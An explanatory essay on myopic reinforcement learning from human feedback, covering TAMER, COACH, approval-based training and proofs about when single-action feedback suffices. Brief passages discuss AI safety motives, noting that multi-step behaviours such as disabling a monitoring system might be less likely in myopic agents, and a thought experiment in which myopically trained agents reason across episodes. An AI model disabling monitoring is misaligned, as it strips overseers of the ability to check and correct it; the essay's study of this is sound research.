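# Myopic agents trained on human feedback: which tasks they can handle, and their use as components of iterated amplification

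## What is a myopic agent, and what is claimed for it?

A myopic agent is a computer program that learns, by trial and error, to take whichever action earns the highest immediate score. Its training takes no account of what the action leads to afterwards. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting numerical scores, and is of most interest when a person gives the scores. A myopic agent can still do useful work on a long task if the person scoring each action thinks ahead.

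*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, suggests that myopic agents might be enough on their own for some tasks and might also serve as parts of more powerful training schemes.

### States, rewards and a messy room

Suppose someone wants to teach a household robot to tidy a room. The *state* at any moment is where the toys lie, where the robot stands, and what its gripper holds. When the robot takes an *action*, such as picking up a toy, the state changes and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from messy room to finish.

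Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, meaning the sum of present and later rewards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step $t$ to the last step $T$ as

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, R(S_k, A_k)$$

where $S_k$ and $A_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, $R$ is the reward for that pair, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the end of the episode counts as much as one now. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

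Suppose the robot has three steps left before guests arrive and earns a reward of 1 for each toy it puts away. It can carry toys by hand, one per step, for rewards of 1, 1 and 1. Or it can spend the first step fetching a basket and then clear three toys per step, for rewards of 0, 3 and 3. Without discounting, the basket plan earns 6 in total and carrying by hand earns 3. With discounting, the basket plan earns $3\gamma + 3\gamma^2$ and carrying by hand earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$, so carrying by hand is better when $\gamma$ is below about 0.37.

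Two more quantities follow from the return. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the robot keeps following its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it, minus the value of the state. If the robot's current policy is to choose between the two plans by coin toss and then stick to its choice, the starting state has an undiscounted value of 4.5, so fetching the basket has an advantage of +1.5 and picking up a single toy has an advantage of −1.5. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) loosely describes the advantage as how much better or worse a choice is than the agent's usual performance. A myopic agent learns from the immediate rewards, which rank the two first moves the other way round, with 0 for the basket and 1 for the toy.

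### Setting the discount factor to zero

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, set the two objectives next to each other. In slightly simplified notation, with $s'$ for the state that follows and $v$ for the value function:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \big)$$

$$\text{myopic:}\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a\, r(s,a)$$

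The myopic objective is the ordinary one with $\gamma = 0$, which removes every term after the first. Equivalently, the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards influence training, is one. A designer could also set the horizon to two steps, or ten, so myopia comes in degrees. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), use "fully myopic" only for $\gamma = 0$.

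A fully myopic robot that gets a reward of 1 per toy will never fetch the basket. Suppose the reward instead comes from a person who watches the robot and knows what baskets are for. The person gives +1 when the robot reaches for the basket and −1 when it picks up a single toy, so the same robot learns to fetch the basket. Its training still ignores every later step, but the person considers those steps when scoring each action.

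A score of this kind is called *approval*, meaning a judgement of one action that includes the effects the judge expects it to have later. Farquhar and colleagues split the reward into an instantaneous part and an approval part, and define the approval part as an overseer's estimate of how far the action improved future prospects. The *overseer* may be a person, a model that has learned from human judgements, or a person with AI assistance. The robot's long-range competence now depends on what the overseer can foresee, so an overseer who doesn't know about baskets will teach it to carry toys one at a time.

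### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

"Myopic" here describes a training objective, and a system trained on that objective does not necessarily reason myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay co-written by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the training might produce the cognition but does not guarantee it.

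An agent trained myopically can still learn to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models produce coherent paragraphs, even though the first phase of training teaches them to predict one next token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training strengthens whatever internal procedure scored well, and many procedures can earn the same score. If the overseer rewards sensible first steps towards a tidy room, a robot can score well by working out a plan for the whole room and taking its first step. Approval may even encourage this, since a robot that can predict where an action leads can better predict whether a far-sighted overseer will like it.

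Hubinger's essay offers a thought experiment for telling the cases apart. In each episode, an agent can press a button that earns +1 now but reduces the next episode's reward by 10. An agent that cares only about the present should press it, and an agent that trades present reward for future reward should not. But suppose an agent cares only about its own episode and reasons that its predecessors think exactly as it does. If they all press, each one after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if they all refrain, each gets 0. So even an agent with no concern for the future might leave the button alone. One can reject this reasoning, and the essay reports no experiment in which a system followed it, but the possibility shows that a discount factor of zero in the training code does not settle how the trained system will behave. Claims about what goes on inside the system need separate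 evidence.

### Two problems with one name

The 2018 suggestion turns on the phrase "credit assignment", which the literature on human feedback uses for two quite different problems.

The older and harder problem is to work out which actions bring about the eventual result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised it in 1961, observing that any success in a long task depends on a huge number of decisions. If a parent looks in after an hour and says that the room is much better, the praise doesn't show which of the robot's several hundred movements helped. Some wasted time and some worked by luck. Pignatelli and colleagues say that feedback usually comes late, is noisy and carries little information about causes. They also give an example in which the agent's first choice alone settles the outcome. Every later choice is optimal, in the sense that nothing better was available,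 but has no effect on the result. So a learner could have a complete record of successful behaviour and still not know which parts of it mattered.

The other problem is that a person who presses a button to praise a robot presses it slightly late, when the robot may already be doing something else. Knox, Stone and Breazeal encountered this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, in which a wheeled robot called Nexi learned from a trainer holding a remote control with one button for positive reward and one for negative. Their software credited each press to whatever Nexi had been doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. A reward could still be credited to the wrong action, because Nexi took a moment to start moving after a change of action. The researchers therefore made every action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see it and respond.

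Knox and colleagues use the phrase "credit assignment" in both senses within a few paragraphs. One module of their system, the "credit assigner", handles the timing, but they also write that their method avoids the credit assignment problem inherent in reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone had made a stronger claim in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), that this difficult problem is no longer present when the human trainer is attentive.

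That is true of the learning algorithm, which only has to predict what score each action will get, but it is misleading about the person and the machine taken together. Somebody still has to work out that the basket will be useful later. Knox and Stone explain that the algorithm is spared this work because the trainer considers the long-term effects of each action before scoring it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge one drawback of this arrangement. The trainer of a myopic agent has to convey the right behaviour in every context, for example that the robot should go left at a certain corner, whereas the trainer of a far-sighted agent could simply reward it for arriving.

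### The 2018 claim

Leike and colleagues use "credit assignment" to mean the long-range problem, and their main proposal, reward modelling, is designed so that the user doesn't have to solve it. A person judges outcomes, a model learns to reproduce those judgements, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent then learns by itself which actions lead to outcomes that the model scores highly. The proposal depends on an explicit assumption that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a person can recognise a tidy room without working out how a robot should tidy it.

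Leike and colleagues discuss myopic reinforcement learning briefly, late in the paper, as an alternative that leaves the problem unsolved but has some advantages. Myopic training gives an agent no incentive to carry out long plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as disabling a monitoring system, might take several steps to pay off, so a myopic agent might be less prone to them, though how much safety this adds is disputed. The trainer also does not need to be able to perform the task. Using TAMER or COACH, two existing algorithms that learn from a trainer's live scores, someone could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one.

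The backflip example is in slight tension with an earlier passage in the same paper, which criticises feedback about the value or advantage of actions because it requires the user to know how to produce approximately optimal behaviour. The two are consistent if someone can know how to do a thing without being able to do it. A gymnastics coach with bad knees, for example, can still know when the gymnast should tuck. But the coach does need a sound opinion about each movement, and for many tasks nobody has a sound opinion about each action.

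Leike and colleagues name two drawbacks of this dependence on the user's opinion. The first is that it limits the agent's ingenuity, and so its performance. The user gives a low score to any action whose merit they cannot see, even if it would have turned out well. The standard example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a myopic agent trained on human approval would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

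The second drawback is that the user becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Suppose the robot clears the worktop by putting the bleach in a low cupboard, the room looks better, and the user presses the approval button. A week later a toddler opens the cupboard. An ordinary agent whose episode ran that long, and whose reward included a penalty for the accident, could in principle learn from the penalty not to put bleach there. A myopic agent is trained to ignore the effect of an action on later rewards, so the later penalty would not discourage it. Unless the user foresees the danger and gives the action a low rating, the robot will keep putting bleach in the cupboard.

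Despite these limits, Leike and colleagues write that myopic agents "might be sufficient" for tasks in which people find credit assignment "reasonably easy". They add that such agents might also serve as "building blocks" of more powerful training schemes, and give iterated amplification as an example. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification as a way to train a model on problems too hard for any person to judge unaided. A person splits each question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model learns from the result.

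Both claims are hedged with "might", and Leike and colleagues ran no experiment on either. In the first, "reasonably easy" could mean that a person usually picks the better of two actions, or that the person's scores are accurate enough for an agent following them to finish the whole task, which is a much stronger condition. Fetching the basket meets both conditions. Storing the bleach shows how a task can seem to meet them when the person has failed to notice a consequence. The two claims also need separate evidence. If a robot tidied a room perfectly under step-by-step approval, that would support the idea that myopic agents suffice for some tasks, but it would be very weak evidence about whether they belong inside iterated amplification.

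## How does an agent learn from feedback on single actions?

TAMER and COACH, the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues mention, let a person train an agent by pressing buttons while it acts. TAMER treats each press as a score for an action and trains the agent to predict these scores. COACH treats a press as a judgment that the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, and makes that action more or less likely accordingly.

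### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement" for trainers who can tell good behaviour from bad but may be unable to program it or demonstrate it. The trainer watches the agent on a screen, presses one key to reward it and another to punish it, and can press several times for emphasis. At every time step the program runs through the same loop:

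1. Add up the presses since the last step to get a number $h$.
2. If $h$ is zero, change nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or gone home satisfied.
3. Otherwise, compare $h$ with the score that the model predicted for the action the trainer was watching, and adjust the model to reduce the error.
4. Predict a score for each action available now, and take the action with the highest prediction.

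The third step is *supervised learning*, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. The examples are actions in particular states and the answers are the trainer's presses. If $\hat{H}(s,a)$ is the predicted score for action $a$ in state $s$, the policy is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

which is the myopic objective with a predicted score in place of the reward. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would.

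In *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to zero, replaces the environment's reward with the trainer's, skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, and turns off random exploration.

An ordinary learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are any good. A TAMER agent has exploration switched off and relies on the trainer's feedback to make it try new actions. Punishment lowers an action's predicted score until another action scores higher, and the agent then tries that one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found this sufficient in their experiments, but they add that it will not work for actions that the trainer is unaware of or cannot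 value.

### Sharing out a late key press

In Tetris, a press made while one piece is falling plainly refers to the piece before it. When an agent acts several times a second, the program has to guess which action the trainer meant. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer aims each press at a single action, and they give every recent action a *credit*, which is the probability that it was the target. They start from a probability density $f$ over the trainer's delay. For an action that began at $t_{\text{start}}$ and ended at $t_{\text{end}}$, and a press at $t_{\text{press}}$,

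$$c = \int_{t_{\text{press}}-t_{\text{end}}}^{t_{\text{press}}-t_{\text{start}}} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A press at 1.0 s must refer to something that happened between 0.4 and 0.8 s. An action lasting from 0.3 to 0.5 s covers 0.1 s of that 0.4 s window, so its credit is 0.25. The next action, from 0.5 to 0.8 s, covers the other 0.3 s and gets 0.75. Anything the agent does after 0.8 s gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it in time.

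The program uses these credits when it updates the model. In the simplest case the model has one weight per action, and both weights start at zero. The predicted score for the press is the credit-weighted sum of the weights, which is 0, so a press of +1 produces an error of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first action's weight rises to 0.025 and the second's to 0.075. If the trainer meant to praise only the second action, the first action's weight should have stayed at zero. Knox and Stone expect such mistakes to do little harm, because the credit is spread over recent events.

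### Tetris, a car in a valley, and bowling

Knox and Stone first tried TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. After practising, each trained an agent for about 15 minutes. By the third game the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game, whereas one of the better autonomous learners needed 120 games to reach 50. But the best autonomous learners eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after 3,000 games or more. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

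The low performance ceiling could come from the trainers' judgement or from the learning algorithm. Knox and Stone suspected the algorithm, perhaps its fixed step size or its simple linear model. The experiment did not test the same trainers with a better learning algorithm, so the cause remains uncertain.

In their second task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of one hill. It is too weak to climb directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. An observer who didn't know this might punish the car for driving away from the goal. But trainers with an AI background were told to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a nearly optimal strategy, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could convey a strategy they already knew.

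Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. The agents acted about every 150 milliseconds and used the delay distribution from the example above. Knox and Stone compared them with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for its results after 3 episodes and the other for its results after 20. The TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout. They beat the second version for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that, though agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

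*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from raw screen images. It also stored every press, trained on each one repeatedly, and changed how the model fits a press. In the original method, the predictions weighted by credit only have to sum to the press, so errors can cancel. With credits of 0.25 and 0.75, predictions of −2 and +2 fit a press of +1. Deep TAMER compares each action's prediction with the press separately and uses the credit to weight the error.

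The test was the Atari game Bowling, in which several deep reinforcement learning agents had scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training. Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals each. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that outscored them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

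This is good evidence that people can teach a task without being able to perform it well, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee the consequences of an action. Warnell and colleagues got their best results by spreading each press over the actions from roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. A distribution that put most of the credit within the last second did worse, and they think this is because trainers waited to see how many pins fell. If so, the trainers were partly scoring outcomes, and the wide window let those scores be credited to the throw. This method suits bowling because the result arrives within seconds.

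### The same action can earn praise or blame

TAMER's model has one score for each action in each state. This is reasonable if the trainer's opinion of each action stays the same, but Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In their instructions for Tetris, they suggested that trainers punish more freely until the desired move appeared and then reward it heavily. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could also explain that.

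James MacGlashan and colleagues tested the point directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so the feedback didn't affect it.

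Everyone saw the same third episode, in which the dog took a safe but roundabout path. The first two episodes differed between groups. In one group the dog had walked straight across the green squares, in another it had already taken the roundabout path, and in the third it had taken the best path. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of the third episode:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean score | Median score |
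|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the same roundabout path | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe path | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group's scores differed from those of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. So people judged the same step differently depending on what they had seen the dog do before.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles the advantage. When the household robot has three steps left before guests arrive, carrying toys by hand is worth 3 in total and the basket plan is worth 6. If the robot usually wanders about and achieves nothing, picking up a toy has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. Once the robot reliably fetches the basket, picking up a single toy has an advantage of −3 and deserves a reprimand. Fetching the basket then has an advantage of zero,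 so the trainer can stop giving feedback on it.

The dog experiment fits this reading only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but participants who saw the same detour three times scored it clearly negative. Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing. The study shows that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, which is a problem for TAMER, but it doesn't show that people's scores equal the advantage.

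### The COACH update

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", has no model of the trainer. It keeps a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, where $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. When the trainer gives feedback $f$ on an action, the program changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in this direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to estimate how good they are. COACH has the same structure, but with the human trainer as the critic.

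Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ that the robot fetches the basket rather than picking up a toy, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, the two actions are equally likely. As before, fetching the basket has an advantage of +1.5 and picking up a toy has an advantage of −1.5. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.5$ for the basket and $-p = -0.5$ for the toy. With a learning rate of 1, fetching the basket changes $\theta$ by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and picking up a toy changes it by $-1.5 \times -0.5 = 0.75$. Either action therefore raises the probability of fetching the basket next time from 50% to about 68%.

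### Why a one-step update can improve the long run

The expected total in this example is $3 + 3p$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $3p(1-p)$, which is also 0.75 at $p = 0.5$. So an update based on one action moved the parameter as far as an update based on the slope of the three-step total would have.

This is a case of the *policy gradient theorem*, which Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return, $d(s)$ a measure of how often the agent visits state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action $a$ and following the current policy afterwards. Then

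$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

All the later consequences of an action are inside $Q$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, an agent can estimate the gradient simply by acting and averaging $\nabla\log\pi \times Q$ over the states and actions that it meets. Subtracting the value of the state, $V(s)$, from $Q(s,a)$ does not change the average, because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1:

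$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\, V(s) = V(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = V(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This leaves the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the average COACH update points in the direction that raises the long-run return fastest, although the program never takes into account what follows the present action. Using the immediate rewards of 0 for the basket and 1 for a toy in the same update would have the opposite effect, because fetching the basket would leave $\theta$ unchanged and picking up a toy would lower it by 0.5.

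The guarantee depends on accurate feedback. The trainer has to judge each action relative to the agent's current policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their signs, since a trainer who gives +1 to both a trivial improvement and a vital one has misreported at least one advantage. Even with perfect feedback, the method is only guaranteed to reach a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. Some other theorems give stronger guarantees under stricter assumptions.

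### Traces of earlier actions

People can't score every action of a robot that makes thirty decisions a second. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades over time:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. An action $k$ steps back counts $\lambda^k$ times as much as the newest one, so a single press can reinforce a sequence of actions. The program also applies each press to a point slightly in the past, to allow for reaction time.

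The trace makes COACH less myopic than it first appears. If a press rewards earlier actions as well as the latest one, then each action receives credit for later presses too. Ignoring the small changes in the policy along the way, an action at step $k$ ends up with a total of

$$f_k + \lambda f_{k+1} + \lambda^2 f_{k+2} + \dots$$

This is a discounted sum of present and future feedback, where $\lambda$ acts as the discount factor. COACH is fully myopic only when $\lambda = 0$. If every press exactly equaled the action's advantage, the future terms would average out to zero, because an agent's average advantage under its own policy is zero by definition. Real feedback is not guaranteed to average out this way.

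### Robots and Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send −1, +1 or +4. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- approaching a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
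- hiding from the ball
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

TAMER learned the first three but not the last two. For those two, the trainer combined simpler behaviours. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4.

TAMER's difficulty came partly from forgetting. In a demonstration designed to show this, the trainer first rewarded the robot with many rapid presses for staying still when the ball was in view. Later, when both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it with one press. The robot then drove forward, because one press was a smaller score than the model had predicted and the program lowered its estimate for staying still until driving forward had the higher estimate.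 In COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes the action more likely.

The +4 press used a trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$. At thirty actions a second, it takes nearly four minutes to fade by half, which is longer than any of the training sessions. Driving to the cylinder is therefore not a success for fully myopic training. The comparison with TAMER is also weak, because it used only one trainer, who had helped to develop COACH and gave feedback in the style that suits it.

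*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and camera images, in a version called Deep COACH. Two of the researchers trained agents in the video game Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback presses. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot the task. Stray credit can do harm, since Deep TAMER's overlapping credit windows led the agent to confuse left turns with right turns, and it could get stuck alternating between them.

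Deep COACH departs from the policy gradient argument in two ways. First, the trainer's feedback counts only as −1 or +1, so it doesn't show the size of an advantage. Second, the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas the theorem requires it to choose at random according to its probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues accepted the second departure because a trainer can't usefully score an agent that behaves erratically. They don't claim that most users would succeed in training the agent, and they leave tests with inexperienced trainers to later work.

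### What replaced live scoring

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017, introduced the method that largely displaced live scoring. It is a form of reward modelling in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues describe it as inspired by TAMER, and both fit a model to human judgements. But Christiano's agent learns to maximise the sum of its scores, not just the next one.

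That takes far more computation. Warnell and colleagues put it at around 10 million steps in a simulator, compared with a few thousand steps of live interaction for Deep TAMER. But nobody has to watch the agent in real time or judge each action, and a few hundred or a few thousand human judgements can guide millions of steps of training. Developers of language models later adopted the same approach, with people comparing answers instead of clips.

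Researchers still use TAMER to teach robots and game-playing agents, though not always in its myopic form. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant called VI-TAMER, which grew out of experiments on discounting human reward. It learns the trainer's scores as TAMER does, but then plans ahead to maximise their sum, with a discount factor close to 1. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of tone of voice as feedback, still used the fully myopic version, which divides each signal among recent actions according to its likely delay.

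## When is feedback on single actions enough to solve a long task?

A myopic agent can perform a task of any length perfectly if the score for each action is the reward it earns now plus the most the agent could earn afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their MONA paper. They also prove a weaker result for an overseer who can foresee only what an expert would earn afterwards.

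### Approval that equals the value of the next state

Suppose an agent can choose "cash", which pays 2 and ends the episode, or "invest", which costs 1 now and pays 5 at the next step, for a total of 4. Without approval, a myopic agent compares 2 with −1 and takes the cash. If the overseer adds an approval of 5 for investing, to account for the later payment, the agent compares 2 with −1 + 5 = 4 and invests. With any approval below 3, it still takes the cash.

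In general, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Leaving out discounting,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The ideal approval is the second term, $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$. The proof has four steps:

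1. The myopic agent takes the action with the highest sum of reward and approval.
2. With ideal approval that sum is $Q^*(s,a)$, so in every state the agent takes the action with the highest $Q^*$.
3. On the last step nothing follows, so this action is simply the one with the highest reward, which is the best choice.
4. On the step before, the action with the highest $Q^*$ is the best choice as long as the agent acts optimally afterwards, which step 3 has just shown. The same argument works back to the start of the task.

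Farquhar and colleagues call this an "existence proof" because it shows that, for every task, some approval makes a myopic agent optimal. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that approval, and an overseer who could calculate $V^*$ would already have solved the task. "Optimal" here means optimal according to the task's reward, so if that reward doesn't account for the danger of storing bleach in a low cupboard, the optimal policy may well store it there.

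### Approval based on an expert's prospects

Suppose the overseer instead scores each action by how much an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. For an expert with policy $\pi$ and value function $V^\pi$, the approval is $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$. The myopic agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state.

On the last step the agent takes the action with the highest reward, so it can't do worse than the expert. On any earlier step, the expert's action would score $V^\pi(s)$, so the action the agent prefers scores at least that much. This score assumes that the expert takes over afterwards. The agent actually continues by itself, but it does at least as well as the expert from the next state, so its true return is at least the score. This is a case of the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

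The agent may still fall short of the best policy. Suppose that after investing, the investor can take the 5 or hold for another step, and that after holding, they can sell for 4 or auction for 12. The expert always takes the cash at the start. If they did invest, they would take the 5, and if they held on, they would sell for 4.

The expert earns 2. The agent invests, because the expert could get 5 from there, and then takes the 5, because holding scores only 4. It earns 4 in total, whereas investing, holding and auctioning would earn 11. The agent would choose the auction if it reached that step, but the approval for holding is based on a sale at 4.

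A second round of training fixes this. If the overseer now bases approval on what the new agent would earn, holding scores 12 and the agent goes on to earn 11. Reinforcement learning researchers call this alternation of evaluation and improvement *policy iteration*. The overseer therefore has to reassess the agent's prospects after each round.

### How wrong can the overseer be?

Both theorems assume exact approval. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that small errors in estimated values can't lead to arbitrarily bad performance. If every estimate of an action's value is within $e$ of the truth, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. This result covers endless tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but similar reasoning works for a task of $T$ steps without discounting.

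Let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be the action's reward plus the overseer's approval, and suppose it is always within $e$ of $Q^*(s,a)$. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $b$ the action that the agent chooses. Then

$$Q^*(s,b) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,b) - e \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,a^*) - e \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a^*) - 2e$$

The first and last inequalities follow from the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the agent chose $b$. So a single choice costs at most $2e$, assuming perfect play afterwards. The agent may not play perfectly afterwards, but its total loss is the sum of what each choice costs:

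$$V^*(s_1) - V(s_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,b_t)\big)\right] \le 2eT$$

Here $V(s_1)$ is the agent's own expected return. The equality holds because each $Q^*(s_t,b_t)$ is the reward at that step plus the expected $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Every $V^*$ after the first therefore cancels in the sum, which leaves $V^*(s_1)$ minus the rewards the agent earned.

The agent still picks the best action if that action's value exceeds every other action's by more than $2e$, because errors of at most $e$ can't change which action ranks first. In the cash example, the action values are 4 and 2, so errors below 1 don't change the choice.

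Some larger errors are harmless too. An approval of 3.5 for investing is 1.5 too low, but the agent still invests because the overseer has valued the cash correctly. Only the difference between the errors on the two actions matters, so an overseer who overrates every action in a state by 10 doesn't change the agent's choice.

This gives a precise meaning to "easy credit assignment". Write $\epsilon(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$ for the overseer's error. Credit assignment is easy in a state if, for every inferior action $b$,

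$$\epsilon(s,b) - \epsilon(s,a^*) \;<\; Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,b)$$

The condition is that the overseer's error in comparing two actions is smaller than the real difference between them. If it holds in every state the agent meets, single-action feedback solves the whole task. This condition is the stronger of the two readings of Leike and colleagues' "reasonably easy". In practice the agent learns a model of the overseer's scores, and the errors in that model also count. Whether people can judge actions this accurately is an empirical question.

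Failing this test loses little reward when the actions are nearly equal in value, unless the overseer keeps repeating the same mistake. Suppose that "finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, "wait" gives no reward and changes nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. Finishing is worth 1, and waiting one step before finishing is worth 0.99. An overseer who underrates finishing by 0.006 and overrates waiting by 0.006 scores them at 0.994 and 0.996. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and never finishes. It loses the entire reward, although a single wait would have lost only 0.01. Singh and Yee's formula gives a maximum loss of 2 × 0.006 / 0.01 = 1.2, which is consistent with this loss of 1.

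Singh and Yee add that an agent can lose little discounted reward and still be far from success. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal twenty steps away has a present value of about one millionth, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing by this measure.

A single large error, such as overlooking the danger of the bleach, can also cause a large loss. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language model agents, describes a task in which neither of two first actions gives an immediate reward, but one leads to a reward of $M$ on the next step. If the scores for single steps favour the other action, an agent that follows them loses $M$, which can be arbitrarily large. This is consistent with the bound, because scores that rank the two actions wrongly must be off by at least $M/2$ for at least one of them.

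### Looking two steps ahead can be worse than looking one

Training an agent over a slightly longer horizon does not always make up for an overseer's poor foresight, because it can lead the agent to a worse outcome. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an example that involves no approval. The agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91.

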